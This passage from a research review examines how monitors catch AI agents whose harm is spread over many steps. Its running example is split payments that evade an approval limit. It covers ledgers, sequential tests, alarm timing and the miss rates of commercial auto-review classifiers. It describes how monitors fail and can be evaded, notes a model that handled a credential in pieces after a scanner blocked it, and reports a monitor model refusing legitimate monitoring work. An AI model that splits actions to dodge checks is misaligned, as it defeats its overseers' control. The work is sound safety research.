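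The researchers ran six inexpensive monitors on 1,037 trajectories containing attacks designed to be hard to detect, and set the thresholds using 620 harmless trajectories. At a 5% false alarm rate, the hints improved five of the six monitors, raising the catch rate by up to 19 percentage points. Qwen3.6-Flash, one of the five that improved, still caught only 51.8% of the attacks with the hints.

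It is less clear that the improvement came from linking distant steps. In a smaller test with three monitors, removing the graph of links lowered the catch rate for one and raised it for the other two. Removing everything related to the links lowered the catch rate by 8 points for one monitor and 11 for another, and left the third unchanged.

The researchers also classified 1,200 failures of monitors that had no hints.

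| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The monitor did not notice the attack | 621 |
| It found only part of an attack spread over several steps | 34 |
| It described the harmful behaviour but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 |
| It recognised the attack but gave it too low a score | 272 |

Partial detection was rare, but this doesn't show that monitors are good at combining evidence. Some attacks in the set involved only one harmful action, and if a monitor missed every part of a distributed attack, the failure belongs in the first row rather than under partial detection.

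Using a stronger model as the evaluator helped much more than using it as the extractor. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Qwen3.6-Flash as the evaluator only closed 84% of the gap in AUC between the weaker and stronger pairs, compared with 21% when it was replaced as the extractor only. The extractor might matter more for split bills, because a strong evaluator cannot add up payments that the extractor left out.

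### A ledger of facts

A ledger has fixed columns, so the model that fills it in doesn't have to decide whether each payment is suspicious. For the accounts agent, the ledger might contain these rows.

| Payee | Bill | Bill amount | Payment | Total paid on this bill | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 4471 | $9,300 | $3,100 | $3,100 | None |
| Supplier A | 4471 | $9,300 | $3,100 | $6,200 | None |
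| Supplier A | 4471 | $9,300 | $3,100 | $9,300 | None |

An ordinary program can keep a running total and raise an alarm at the second row, where the total passes $5,000 without approval. But it can only detect what the columns record. Without the bill number, the same rows could describe three legitimate invoices, and none of the columns here would show that the agent had booked a flight before checking the distance.

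*Paranoid Monitors* tests ledgers on records of an agent that reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. The researchers created four types of violation.

| Test | What the agent should do | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Pay the email address that the user gave | Pays an address with one letter different |
| Tracking | Pay the "Logistics Lead", whom a file identifies as Jake | Pays Olivia |
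| Structuring | Avoid a prohibited transfer of $9,500 | Makes three transfers of $3,100, with harmless messages between them |
| Constraints | Pay only for the resort | Spends $500 from the dining budget |

Only the structuring test involves distributed harm as defined earlier. In each of the other three, a single payment is wrong, although the monitor has to find an earlier instruction or file to recognise this.

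The researchers added email and file searches to make records ranging from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. They put the violation at the beginning, middle or end and made 20 trajectories for each combination of length and position. Each trajectory had a harmless counterpart. Seven Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.5, acted as monitors and gave suspicion scores from 1 to 5.

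The main measure was the suspicion gap, the average score of the harmful records minus that of the harmless ones. A gap near zero means the two groups had similar average scores.

The standard monitor read the whole record with general instructions to look for suspicious behaviour. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, its gap shrank as records got longer and was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. The gap fell most sharply in the retrieval and structuring tests and was small at every length in the other two.

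In the ledger version, one model extracted facts from the full record into a ledger, and another scored the ledger without seeing the record. With this method, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most tests even beyond 50,000 tokens. All seven models improved on the constraints test, but the weakest, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little on the more complex tests.

### How much of the improvement came from the ledger

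The two versions also differed in their prompts. For the ledger version, the researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each type of violation, directing the model to check a recipient, a role, a group of repeated payments or a spending restriction. They gave the standard monitor no such guidance and even instructed it that actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious, which may help explain its poor results on the constraints test. A fairer comparison would give a monitor of the full record the same specific questions. Without one, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from shortening the record and how much from specifying which harm to look for.

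The ledger for split payments also did not require a total or a comparison with a limit, which would have been most useful to the second model. It listed only a category, the number of payments, and each recipient and amount. The ledgers for the other three tests ended with a verdict of "pass" or "fail", and the scoring instructions linked a "fail" to the highest scores, but the split-payment ledger had no verdict. The paper reports that its neutral wording sometimes failed to convey that the pattern was harmful, which led to lower suspicion scores even though the ledger preserved all the amounts.

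The extraction prompts used neutral wording because some models refused to judge the split payments. As the standard monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every structuring case below 40,000 tokens and 86.7% of those above 50,000. The researchers think it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. Asking it to parse a log avoided the refusals, but the extraction prompts also described the record as synthetic, which may have contributed.

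The structuring test has two further weaknesses. The researchers made the harmless versions by removing the split payments rather than replacing them with three legitimate ones, so a rule that flagged any three equal transfers could have scored perfectly. Inserted material also made up only 6% of the longest records in this test, compared with more than half in the others. The 6% figure is hard to reconcile with original records of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, so the effect of record length on detecting split payments is less certain than the overall result suggests.

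### Where to cut a record

Any design that uses chunks needs a rule for where to cut. Cutting at a fixed length is simple but can separate an action from its result. If a chunk ended just after the agent sent a payment and the next began with "payment rejected", a monitor could count a payment that never went through. To avoid this when assessing the quality of agent records, *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a method that cuts only at safe points, such as after a result or when the user gives a new instruction, unless the chunk reaches a maximum length first.

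Cutting the record where the agent changes tasks would produce chunks that are easier to understand. *AgentPProf* (2026) uses a model to find these changes in order to work out what an agent uses its resources for. It names each stretch of work and divides it further where possible. In one session, it found a stretch about deploying a system and, within it, the point where the agent switched from writing configuration to investigating a login problem.

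*AgentPProf* assumes that a task occupies one continuous stretch of the record. A split bill breaks this assumption because the agent leaves the bill and returns to it later. If the monitor judged each stretch separately, cutting at task changes would put each payment in its own chunk and hide the total, as fixed cuts did. However, the profiler also groups stretches with the same name. A monitor that did this could gather all the work on supplier payments before judging it, and then sort the payments by bill.

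A third option is to cut the record at points of surprise, as event segmentation theory suggests people do. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) uses a similar rule to extract reusable skills, cutting wherever one action differs sharply from the last. This rule can make too many cuts, for instance when a user switches from clicking to typing within the same task. The paper suggests cutting where a model fails to predict the next action, but leaves this for future work.

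None of these systems monitors for harm, and no one seems to have published a test of a monitor that cuts records at event boundaries. Better boundaries may not be enough. In the case of the split bill, cutting at surprising events would mark the interruptions between the routine payments, not the payments themselves. Sorting steps by bill, file or customer would group related steps wherever the cuts fell.

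### Adding up evidence from many steps

Some harm leaves a weak trace in many steps instead of strong evidence in a few. A drifting agent might read slightly more files outside its task than an honest one. No single file would justify an alarm, but a monitor could add up the evidence.

Averaging the suspicion scores is a poor way to combine weak evidence. If three steps score 0.6 and the other 597 score zero, the average is 0.003. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), a paper on attacks spread over a conversation, argues for accumulating evidence instead, and notes that some security software already adds a user's small anomalies into one risk score. Brown and colleagues also sum the highest scores in a cluster when they look for attacks across accounts. But a plain sum grows with the length of the record, so 5,000 harmless steps that score 0.01 each add up to 50.

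The statistician Abraham Wald developed a solution in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. It lets ordinary steps count against an alarm. Here h(x) and b(x) are again the probabilities of observing x, now a single step, in harmful and harmless activity. The monitor then works as follows:

1. It starts with a sum of zero.
2. After each step, it adds log[h(x)/b(x)], the log-likelihood ratio. This is positive if the step is more common in harmful activity and negative if it is more common in harmless activity.
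3. It raises an alarm if the sum reaches an upper limit, clears the trajectory if the sum reaches a lower limit, and otherwise reads another step.

Suppose agents read a file outside their task in 10% of ordinary steps and in 15% of steps in harmful trajectories. The monitor adds ln(0.15/0.10), about 0.41, to its score for each step with such a read, and ln(0.85/0.90), about −0.06, for each step without one.

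| Step | Harmless | Harmful | Ratio | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a file outside the task | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | +0.4055 |
| Anything else | 90% | 85% | 0.944 | −0.0572 |

In a harmful trajectory, the average addition per step is

0.15 × 0.4055 − 0.85 × 0.0572 ≈ 0.0122

If the upper limit corresponds to evidence of 100 to 1, the sum has to reach log 100, or about 4.605. Dividing this by the unrounded average per step gives an average wait of about 376 steps, with a standard deviation of about 260. Over 376 steps, a harmful agent would read about 56 files outside its task and an ordinary one about 38. If harmful agents read such files in 30% of their steps instead of 15%, the average wait would fall to about 30 steps.

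If one trajectory in 1,000 is harmful to begin with, evidence of 100 to 1 raises the odds of harm to 100 to 999. That is a probability of about 9%, not 99%, which may be enough to justify a closer look but not to accuse anyone.

The upper limit also controls false alarms. On harmless steps, the average ratio is 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944, which equals 1. The product of the ratios therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, so at most 1% of harmless trajectories set off an alarm, however long they are.

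This test would be nearly useless for detecting the split bill. Even if each of the three payments were as informative as a file outside the task, together they would multiply the odds by only 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the hundreds of ordinary steps between them would lower the total again. Separate scores also wouldn't show that the payments were for the same bill.

### Detecting a change partway through

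Wald's test suits a trajectory that is harmful from the start. An agent that works normally for 1,000 steps and then begins to drift is harder to catch, because the test may already have ended with a verdict of harmless. If the monitor had no lower limit, the sum would be about −10.9 by then, and it would take roughly 1,270 harmful steps to reach the alarm threshold.

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", avoids this by never letting the sum fall below zero. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies it to false statements by language models, gives the rule in this form:

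new sum = max(0, old sum + log[h(x)/b(x)])

If an agent turns harmful after 1,000 ordinary steps, the total is now near zero when the harm begins, so the detection delay is again a few hundred steps. For a given false alarm rate, the log-likelihood ratio gives the shortest delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* derives how much longer the delay is with any other score.

Because the sum restarts from zero, it has repeated chances to reach the limit by accident. With the limit at 4.605, a standard approximation gives roughly one false alarm for every 10,000 harmless steps. Doubling the limit would make false alarms about 100 times rarer but roughly double the time taken to detect harmful behaviour.

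A monitor can use CUSUM without classifying steps into types. *SafeDream* (2026) converts the risk score of each turn in a conversation into log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds up the differences. If that average corresponded to a score of 0.2, each turn scoring 0.3 would add about 0.54. The sum would pass 4.605 at the ninth such turn, although no turn came near a threshold of, say, 0.7.

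Subtracting exactly the harmless average could be a problem in a long session, because the sum tends to drift upwards even if every step is harmless. Harmless steps push it up as much as down, but it can't go below zero. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* makes the textbook choice of subtracting a value between the harmless and harmful averages, so that harmless steps bring the sum back towards zero.

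### When the sum is misleading

The calculations so far assume that each step provides new evidence, but agents often repeat themselves, retrying a failed command several times or opening five files because of one decision. Suppose every decision leaves five identical entries in the record and the monitor treats them as independent. When the sum reaches 100 to 1, the real evidence is the fifth root of 100, or about 2.5 to 1. The ceiling on the false alarm rate then rises from 1% to about 40%.

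*E-valuator* (2025) does not assume independence. It applies a sequential test to the scores that another model gives an agent's steps, and learns how whole series of scores differ between successful and failed runs. This requires labelled examples of both, including enough long runs to learn what late scores look like, but a company may have few examples of distributed harm.

The designer of a sequential test also needs to know what harmful activity looks like. The example assumes that harmful agents read files outside their task in 15% of steps. If the real share is 11%, the average addition to the sum is about −0.006, so the trajectory tends to look more innocent as it gets longer, even though the agent reads more of these files than usual. The sum rises on average only if the share is above about 12.4%.

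Even when the sum tends to fall, a chance run of high-scoring steps can push it over the limit and raise an alarm. *Many Steps into One* (2026) corrects an earlier theorem that the expected delay of CUSUM is infinite in this case. The expected delay is finite but grows as a power of the odds required for an alarm. When the test has the right pattern, the delay grows only with the logarithm of those odds.

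A company could test for many harmful patterns at once, but detection would take longer. With 100 patterns, it could keep the overall false alarm rate of Wald's test below 1% by requiring evidence of 10,000 to 1 for each. The average wait in the original example would then double to about 750 steps. The company would still miss any pattern not on its list.

The alternative is to learn only what normal activity looks like. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) trains a predictor on healthy runs, measures how far each new step departs from the prediction, and adds up the departures with CUSUM. The paper argues that a monitor with a short memory never raises an alarm during slow drift, because each step is predictable from the last. Small persistent errors can still build up in the sum. This method needs no examples of harm, but it works only if harmful runs depart from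 the predictions more than normal runs do. It may therefore miss harm split across three ordinary payments, or raise a false alarm on a legitimate task that is new to it.

Adding scores can also count the same evidence twice. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of *E-valuator* with a monitor that raises an alarm when one score crosses a fixed threshold. The threshold monitor was competitive on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, and it raised its correct alarms earlier. However, one version of *E-valuator* caught more of the harmful conversations in one of the two sets.

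In the conversation tests, each score came from a model that had read everything up to that point, so a late score could already reflect early evidence. The simple rule's success in those tests therefore doesn't show that accumulation is unnecessary for a monitor that scores each step without seeing the earlier ones.

The quality of the scores mattered a lot in these tests. With a tolerated false alarm rate of about 30%, monitors that took their scores from a model trained to check each step of a mathematical solution caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions by Mistral-7B, a small model. Monitors that used Mistral-7B's own confidence caught about half.

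## Whether the alarm comes in time and how many alarms are false

A catch rate counts an alarm the same wherever it comes in a trajectory. If the accounts agent has already made all three payments, an alarm can help the company investigate or ask for its money back, but it can't stop the payments. An alarm can also come too early and interrupt work that may turn out to be harmless.

### The harm window

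Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, mark a harm window in each harmful trajectory. The window opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it takes the action that completes the harmful goal. An alarm before the window is early, one inside it is timely, and one after it is late.

One of their invented trajectories has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. A message can be a user's request, the agent's own text, a tool call or a tool's result. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it to a company's staff at message 25, and sends stolen financial data to an outsider at message 68. The window therefore runs from 25 to 68. An alarm at message 14 would be early because nobody has received the draft, and an alarm at message 71 would be late because the agent has already sent the data.

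In the split bill example, the first payment of $3,100 is not yet evidence of harm, because an honest agent could pay part of a $9,300 bill and then ask a manager to approve the rest. The window for a timely alarm opens when the agent proposes the second payment, which would take the total to $6,200, and closes when the third payment goes through.

| When the alarm comes | Timing | What it can prevent |
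|---|---|---|
| At the first payment | Early | A part-payment that may be legitimate |
| When the agent proposes the second payment | Timely | The breach of the $5,000 limit |
| Between the second and third payments | Timely | The last $3,100 |
| After the third payment | Late | Nothing, though the company may recover some money |

The best moment to raise the alarm is after the agent has proposed the second payment but before the software sends it. To do that, the monitor has to check actions before they run, with the bill and the first payment in its input. A monitor that reads the record in blocks of 100,000 tokens would usually reach the second payment after it had gone through, and could then prevent only the third. If the agent had written at the start that it would split the bill to avoid approval, a monitor that read the agent's reasoning could raise the alarm before any money moved.

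Some distributed harm leaves less time for an alarm. If the agent had made two payments of $4,650, the second would have both supplied the evidence and completed the harm, so only a check before that payment could have come in time. With gradual drift, no single trade marks the point where the investment fund departs from its goal. Someone has to choose when the window for a timely alarm opens, for example when more than 30% of the money is in stocks that don't serve the goal.

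### A benchmark that scores timing

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford built a benchmark of about 6,200 trajectories. They started from existing test material, such as harmful goals that other researchers had split into 3 to 13 innocent-looking requests. They then used Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight Google model, to write the agent's messages and simulate the tools' results.

| Part of the benchmark | Trajectories |
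|---|---|
| Harmful goals split into requests, and harmless tasks with the same structure | 1,165 (582 harmful) |
| The same harmful goals with unrelated harmless requests mixed in | 582 |
| Copies of harmful trajectories in which the agent refuses partway through | 1,644 |
| Tasks in which the agent reads a planted instruction | 2,828 (1,881 harmful) |

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 used general-purpose models with different instructions and three used guard models. The table gives results on the split-up requests for four configurations, all with Gemma as the monitor and a false alarm rate of at most 10%. The researchers chose the best threshold for each measure, so the threshold can differ between the last two columns.

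| What the monitor does | AUC | Catch rate | First alarm inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Reads everything so far and judges the tasks as a whole | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Reads everything so far and judges the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Extracts suspicious passages and judges those | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

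The AUC of 0.904 is surprisingly high for a monitor that sees one message at a time. If the messages in harmful trajectories had looked just like those in harmless ones, the AUC would have been close to 0.5. Differences in trajectory length explain little of the result, although longer trajectories give such a monitor more chances to raise an alarm. Without the mixed-in requests, harmful trajectories averaged 30 messages and harmless ones 28, and the AUC was still 0.909.

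So most of the harmful trajectories probably contain at least one message that looks suspicious by itself. The labels also support this. The window opens at the first action that is harmful in itself, such as breaking into an account, and the labelling model found such an action in 1,059 of the 1,164 harmful trajectories. Many of the agent's steps look suspicious, even though each of the users' requests may look innocent. This report doesn't count a trajectory as distributed harm if any single step is harmful alone, so the AUC of 0.960 is weak evidence that a monitor would catch a split bill.

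The small difference in AUC also understates how much the earlier messages helped. At the 10% limit on false alarms, the monitor that saw only the current message missed 21.6% of harmful trajectories, while the one that judged the tasks as a whole missed 4.4%.

That second monitor failed on planted instructions, with an AUC of 0.521. The harmless trajectories in this part of the benchmark also contain a planted instruction, which the agent ignores, and the monitor reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent followed it. When the researchers prompted it to judge the agent's latest action instead, its AUC rose to 0.985.

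### Why the alarms came early

The best configuration in the table raised its first alarm inside the window in only about half of the harmful trajectories. That figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold on the same trajectories they used to measure the result. When they chose the threshold on separate harmless trajectories, the first alarm was timely in 37.8% of harmful trajectories, early in 52.0% and late in 1.9%. The monitor never flagged the other 8.3%.

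The threshold affects timing because suspicion often builds gradually. Suppose a monitor scores messages 14, 25 and 68 of the email example at 6, 8 and 9 out of 10. With a threshold of 5, the first alarm comes at message 14, which is early. With a threshold of 7, it comes at message 25, just as the window opens. A threshold above 9 would produce no alarm. A higher threshold can improve timing while lowering the catch rate.

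Many of the early alarms were reasonable. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 came while the agent was preparing for harm, for instance by drafting a deceptive message or looking for someone's login details. Two came at steps that were already harmful, where the label was a little late, and one had no good reason. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the share of timely alarms by 14 to 27 percentage points across the five configurations they compared.

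An early alarm is less useful when the preparation looks like ordinary work. There are few innocent reasons to send staff a fake security notice asking for their passwords, but many to make a first payment of $3,100. A monitor that flagged every such payment would catch the split bill early, but it would also raise false alarms on nearly every honest supplier payment.

Trajectories in which the agent refuses test whether a monitor responds to the agent's actions or to the user's request. When the agent refused at the point where the window would have opened, it never did anything harmful, so the researchers counted any alarm as false. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these trajectories. Monitors that judged the tasks as a whole flagged 82% to 99% with nine of the ten models tested. They usually treated the refusal itself as evidence of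 harm, giving it an average score of 8 or more out of 10. Some of these alarms might be useful to a company looking for malicious users, but reviewing them would take time without preventing any harm by the agent.

The benchmark's data also limits its evidence about timing. Gemma wrote every agent message and was also the main monitor, although other models gave a broadly similar pattern. Claude Opus 5 decided where the windows opened for the split-up requests. When GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the same trajectories, it chose the same message in only 27, mostly because the two models disagreed about whether an action was harmful. The typical window was ten messages long, so a disagreement of a few messages about where it opened can turn a timely alarm into an early one.

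### Alarms within three steps

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures timing differently, using a label in each harmful trajectory that marks the step at which a coding agent first departs from its task. The early intervention rate is the share of detected cases in which the first alarm comes at that step or within the next three. Alarms before that step get no credit.

| Monitor | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Early intervention rate |
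|---|---|---|---|
| 847 fixed text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reading step by step | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 |

The text patterns timed their alarms no better than a monitor that flagged a random step, which would score 0.24. On average, their first alarm came five steps before the agent did anything wrong, because the patterns matched ordinary code. Their catch rate of 86.1% is therefore weak evidence that they recognised the harm.

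GPT-4.1-mini's early intervention rate of 0.89 covers only the harmful trajectories it caught. Multiplying that by the catch rate gives the share of all harmful trajectories it flagged promptly, about 85%. But this test had only 216 trajectories. On a larger set of 1,278, the catch rate was 62%, the false alarm rate 36.4% and the early intervention rate 0.59. Felicia and colleagues say the harmless trajectories in the larger set were artificially hard for this monitor. That may explain the extra false alarms, but it doesn't obviously explain the lower catch rate.

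A delay of three steps can also be too long. If the harmful step deletes a database, an alarm two steps later still counts as early intervention, even though it comes after the data is gone. On the larger set, only 34% of GPT-4.1-mini's alarms came at the harmful step or the one after it.

StepShield mainly tests how quickly a monitor notices one bad step. Its trajectories have 3 to 20 steps, and seeing earlier steps helped the monitor only a little. In the larger set, the early intervention rate was 0.52 when GPT-4.1-mini saw only the current step, 0.59 when it also saw the previous five steps, and 0.55 when it saw all the earlier steps. A monitor looking for split payments would probably gain much more from seeing earlier steps.

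### When harm is rare

In StepShield's full test set, 8.1% of trajectories are harmful. At that rate, about 60% of GPT-4.1-mini's alarms would be real, using the results from the smaller test. Harm is probably much rarer among a company's own agents, and the share of real alarms then falls sharply:

share of alarms that are real = (catch rate × share harmful) / (catch rate × share harmful + false alarm rate × share harmless)

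Suppose one trajectory in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful trajectories and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million trajectories, it produces these alarms.

| | Trajectories | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, about 0.94%. A perfect catch rate would raise that share to just 0.99%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 49%.

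A false alarm rate that low is hard to verify. If a monitor raises no alarms on n harmless trajectories, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless trajectories with no false alarms. Pramod and colleagues used 525 harmless trajectories to evaluate monitors on split-up requests, which is enough to compare monitors at a 10% false alarm rate but far too few to verify a rate below 0.01%.

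A second check can remove many false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions before they run. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, a fast first check had a false alarm rate of 8.5%. A slower check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%. However, on a separate set, it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The second check helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first, and both might wrongly flag three honest payments for three similar invoices.

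### Many checks on one trajectory

False alarms add up over repeated checks, as in Hu and Wang's example of 100 steps, even when each check rarely makes a mistake. If a monitor makes 200 independent checks, each with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of harmless trajectories it flags is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If one trajectory in 10,000 were harmful and the monitor caught 95% of harmful trajectories, only about one alarm in 1,900 would be real. To flag no more than 1% of harmless trajectories, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.005% per check.

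Real checks are rarely independent. An unusual but honest payment might set off an alarm at every later check, so false alarms would be concentrated in fewer trajectories. In this example, the share of harmless trajectories with a false alarm can't exceed 20%, however the checks are related, but it could be well below 18%. A company can account for this by scoring many complete harmless trajectories and setting the threshold from the highest score in each.

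Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action would lead to at least one false alarm in about 55% of sessions with 200 independent checks. In practice, alarms seem to affect fewer sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a blocked action, counting correct and mistaken blocks. Those sessions may have involved fewer than 200 checks, or the blocks may have been concentrated in a few sessions.

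### Choosing a response

Whether a company can tolerate a monitor whose alarms are mostly false depends on how much each false alarm costs. In the example with one check per trajectory, there are about 105 false alarms for every real one. If each false alarm takes $5 of a manager's time, the company spends about $530 on them per real case. If each one ends a session and wastes $200 of work, the company loses about $21,000 per real case.

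| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What a correct alarm can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action and let the agent continue | Usually one retry | That action, though the agent may find another route |
| Hold the action and ask the user | An interruption, and perhaps less attention to the next question | That action, if the user recognises the danger |
| Pause the session | Delay, and possibly half-finished work | Everything after the pause |
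| Send the finished trajectory to a reviewer | The reviewer's time | Repeated harm, and effects that people can still reverse |

Most of the published evidence from 2026 on blocking actions comes from coding agents. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. The classifier's 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

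*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A separate agent decides whether Codex may act outside its protected workspace. According to OpenAI, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it sees. The reviewing agent catches 90.3% of overeager actions, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026).

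An outside test of Anthropic's system gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, across 253 actions, the system missed 81.0% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. One reason for the high miss rate is that the system lets the agent edit files inside its project without review. But the miss rate was still 70.3% among the kinds of action the classifier does review. The tests used different tasks, so neither 17% nor 81% is a reliable estimate for another company's agents.

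These figures are for single actions. The design of Anthropic's classifier could make a split bill hard to detect. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, partly so that instructions planted in those results can't influence it. If the agent learned about the $9,300 bill from an email, the classifier's input would include the payments but not the bill. It could connect them only if the payment calls included a bill number or the user had mentioned the bill.

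Blocking can also encourage an agent to divide an action into smaller ones, as in the OpenAI incident where a model handled a credential in pieces after a scanner stopped it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both limit repeated attempts. Anthropic's system stops the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's documentation gives limits of three blocks in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within a single turn. If every sixth action were blocked, an agent would reach Anthropic's limit after 120 reviews but never reach OpenAI's.

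**Asking the user.** Anthropic found that users accept 97% of permission prompts. In a study it ran with 1,053 paid testers, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with the research on long shifts and rare targets.

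The testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. A user might catch more if the question included the relevant evidence, such as "This would bring unapproved payments on bill 4471 to $6,200. Continue?"

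Pausing the session does little harm when the remaining work can wait. The company could hold the second supplier payment until a manager had checked the bill, and a mistaken hold would only make a legitimate payment a little late. But pausing an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the company's systems unusable, so the monitor would need to raise the alarm before the move began or wait for a safe stopping point.

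The agent also has to stop the related work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an agent keeps acting during a review, other actions may depend on the disputed one by the time it is rejected. If the accounts agent could make the third payment while a manager considered the second, the review would protect less of the money.

**Reviewing the finished trajectory** interrupts no one, but it comes too late to prevent harm that can't be reversed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how AI companies monitor their own coding agents, with human reviewers handling tens of cases a week and receiving each one around 30 minutes after the interaction ends. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* gives a similar delay for OpenAI's system and says the company plans to check actions before they run.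 In the earlier example of five transfers of $4,800, all $24,000 left the account within half an hour.

Many developers also wait until the end to check an agent's work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that its participants rarely watched their agents work, possibly because they gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. Waiting until the end is less safe in a long session, where the agent can send money or data before anyone looks at the result.

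Reviewing finished work can still show how much a monitor misses. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is encouraging, but employees may not notice, and so not report, much of the harm that is spread across many steps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people also review a sample of the trajectories that the monitor did not flag. When harm is as rare as one case in 10,000, a random sample would have to be very large to contain any. Reviewers would do better to include more of the cases they expect the monitor to miss, such as bills paid in several parts, and adjust for this when they estimate the overall miss rate.

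## Whether findings about people apply to AI monitors

If AI monitors failed for the same reasons as people, researchers could use decades of psychology experiments to predict what monitors will miss. The argument runs as follows:

1. People understand an activity through a mental model of the current event.
2. They therefore miss harm whose steps fit that model or fall in different events.
3. AI monitors process long activity in a relevantly similar way.
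4. So AI monitors will miss the same harm.

The conclusion can be true even if the third premise is false. A monitor that receives one payment at a time will miss a split bill because no single payment contains the evidence, regardless of how people's minds work. So a monitor's failure on such a case is not, by itself, evidence for the argument.

### The premises about people

The event segmentation studies described earlier support the first premise well. Researchers dispute what makes people update their event models, but the argument depends only on people having such models.

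The second premise is less secure, because most of the experiments tested memory or the detection of small changes and did not involve harm. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about steps that fit the observer's model. In the study, 12 employees of a large technology firm judged answers from a web-browsing agent. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the process, compared with 65% when the display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

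*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing people on distributed harm. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer has to connect the request with the earlier copying to notice the problem. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. In a local violation, the request itself reveals the harm, for instance by naming a prohibited recipient.

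Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Those who saw a full log in time order approved 36% of the cumulative violations (29 of 80) and 25% of the local ones (10 of 40). The second premise predicts a gap in this direction, but with so few cases it could be due to chance. The study also didn't vary the number of event boundaries, so it can't show that they caused the gap. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the same group approved 7 of 30, so longer chains did not obviously make the harm harder to see.

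### Similar errors with different causes

The third premise requires more than a list of mistakes that people and monitors both make. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitoring program that tracks which files came from which sources and checks each action against the user's instructions. It doesn't use an AI model for these checks.

| Reviewer | Local violations missed | Cumulative violations missed |
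|---|---|---|
| People with a log in time order | 25% | 36% |
| People with the same facts linked together | 18% | 28% |
| Program that tracks files | 5% | 14% |

The people and the program faced different test cases, so the table can't show which was better. But all three did 9 to 11 percentage points worse on cumulative violations. The program has no model of the current event and doesn't get distracted, so the same pattern of errors can arise without the causes that psychologists propose for people.

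AI monitors also differ from one another in what they have available when the accounts agent makes its third payment.

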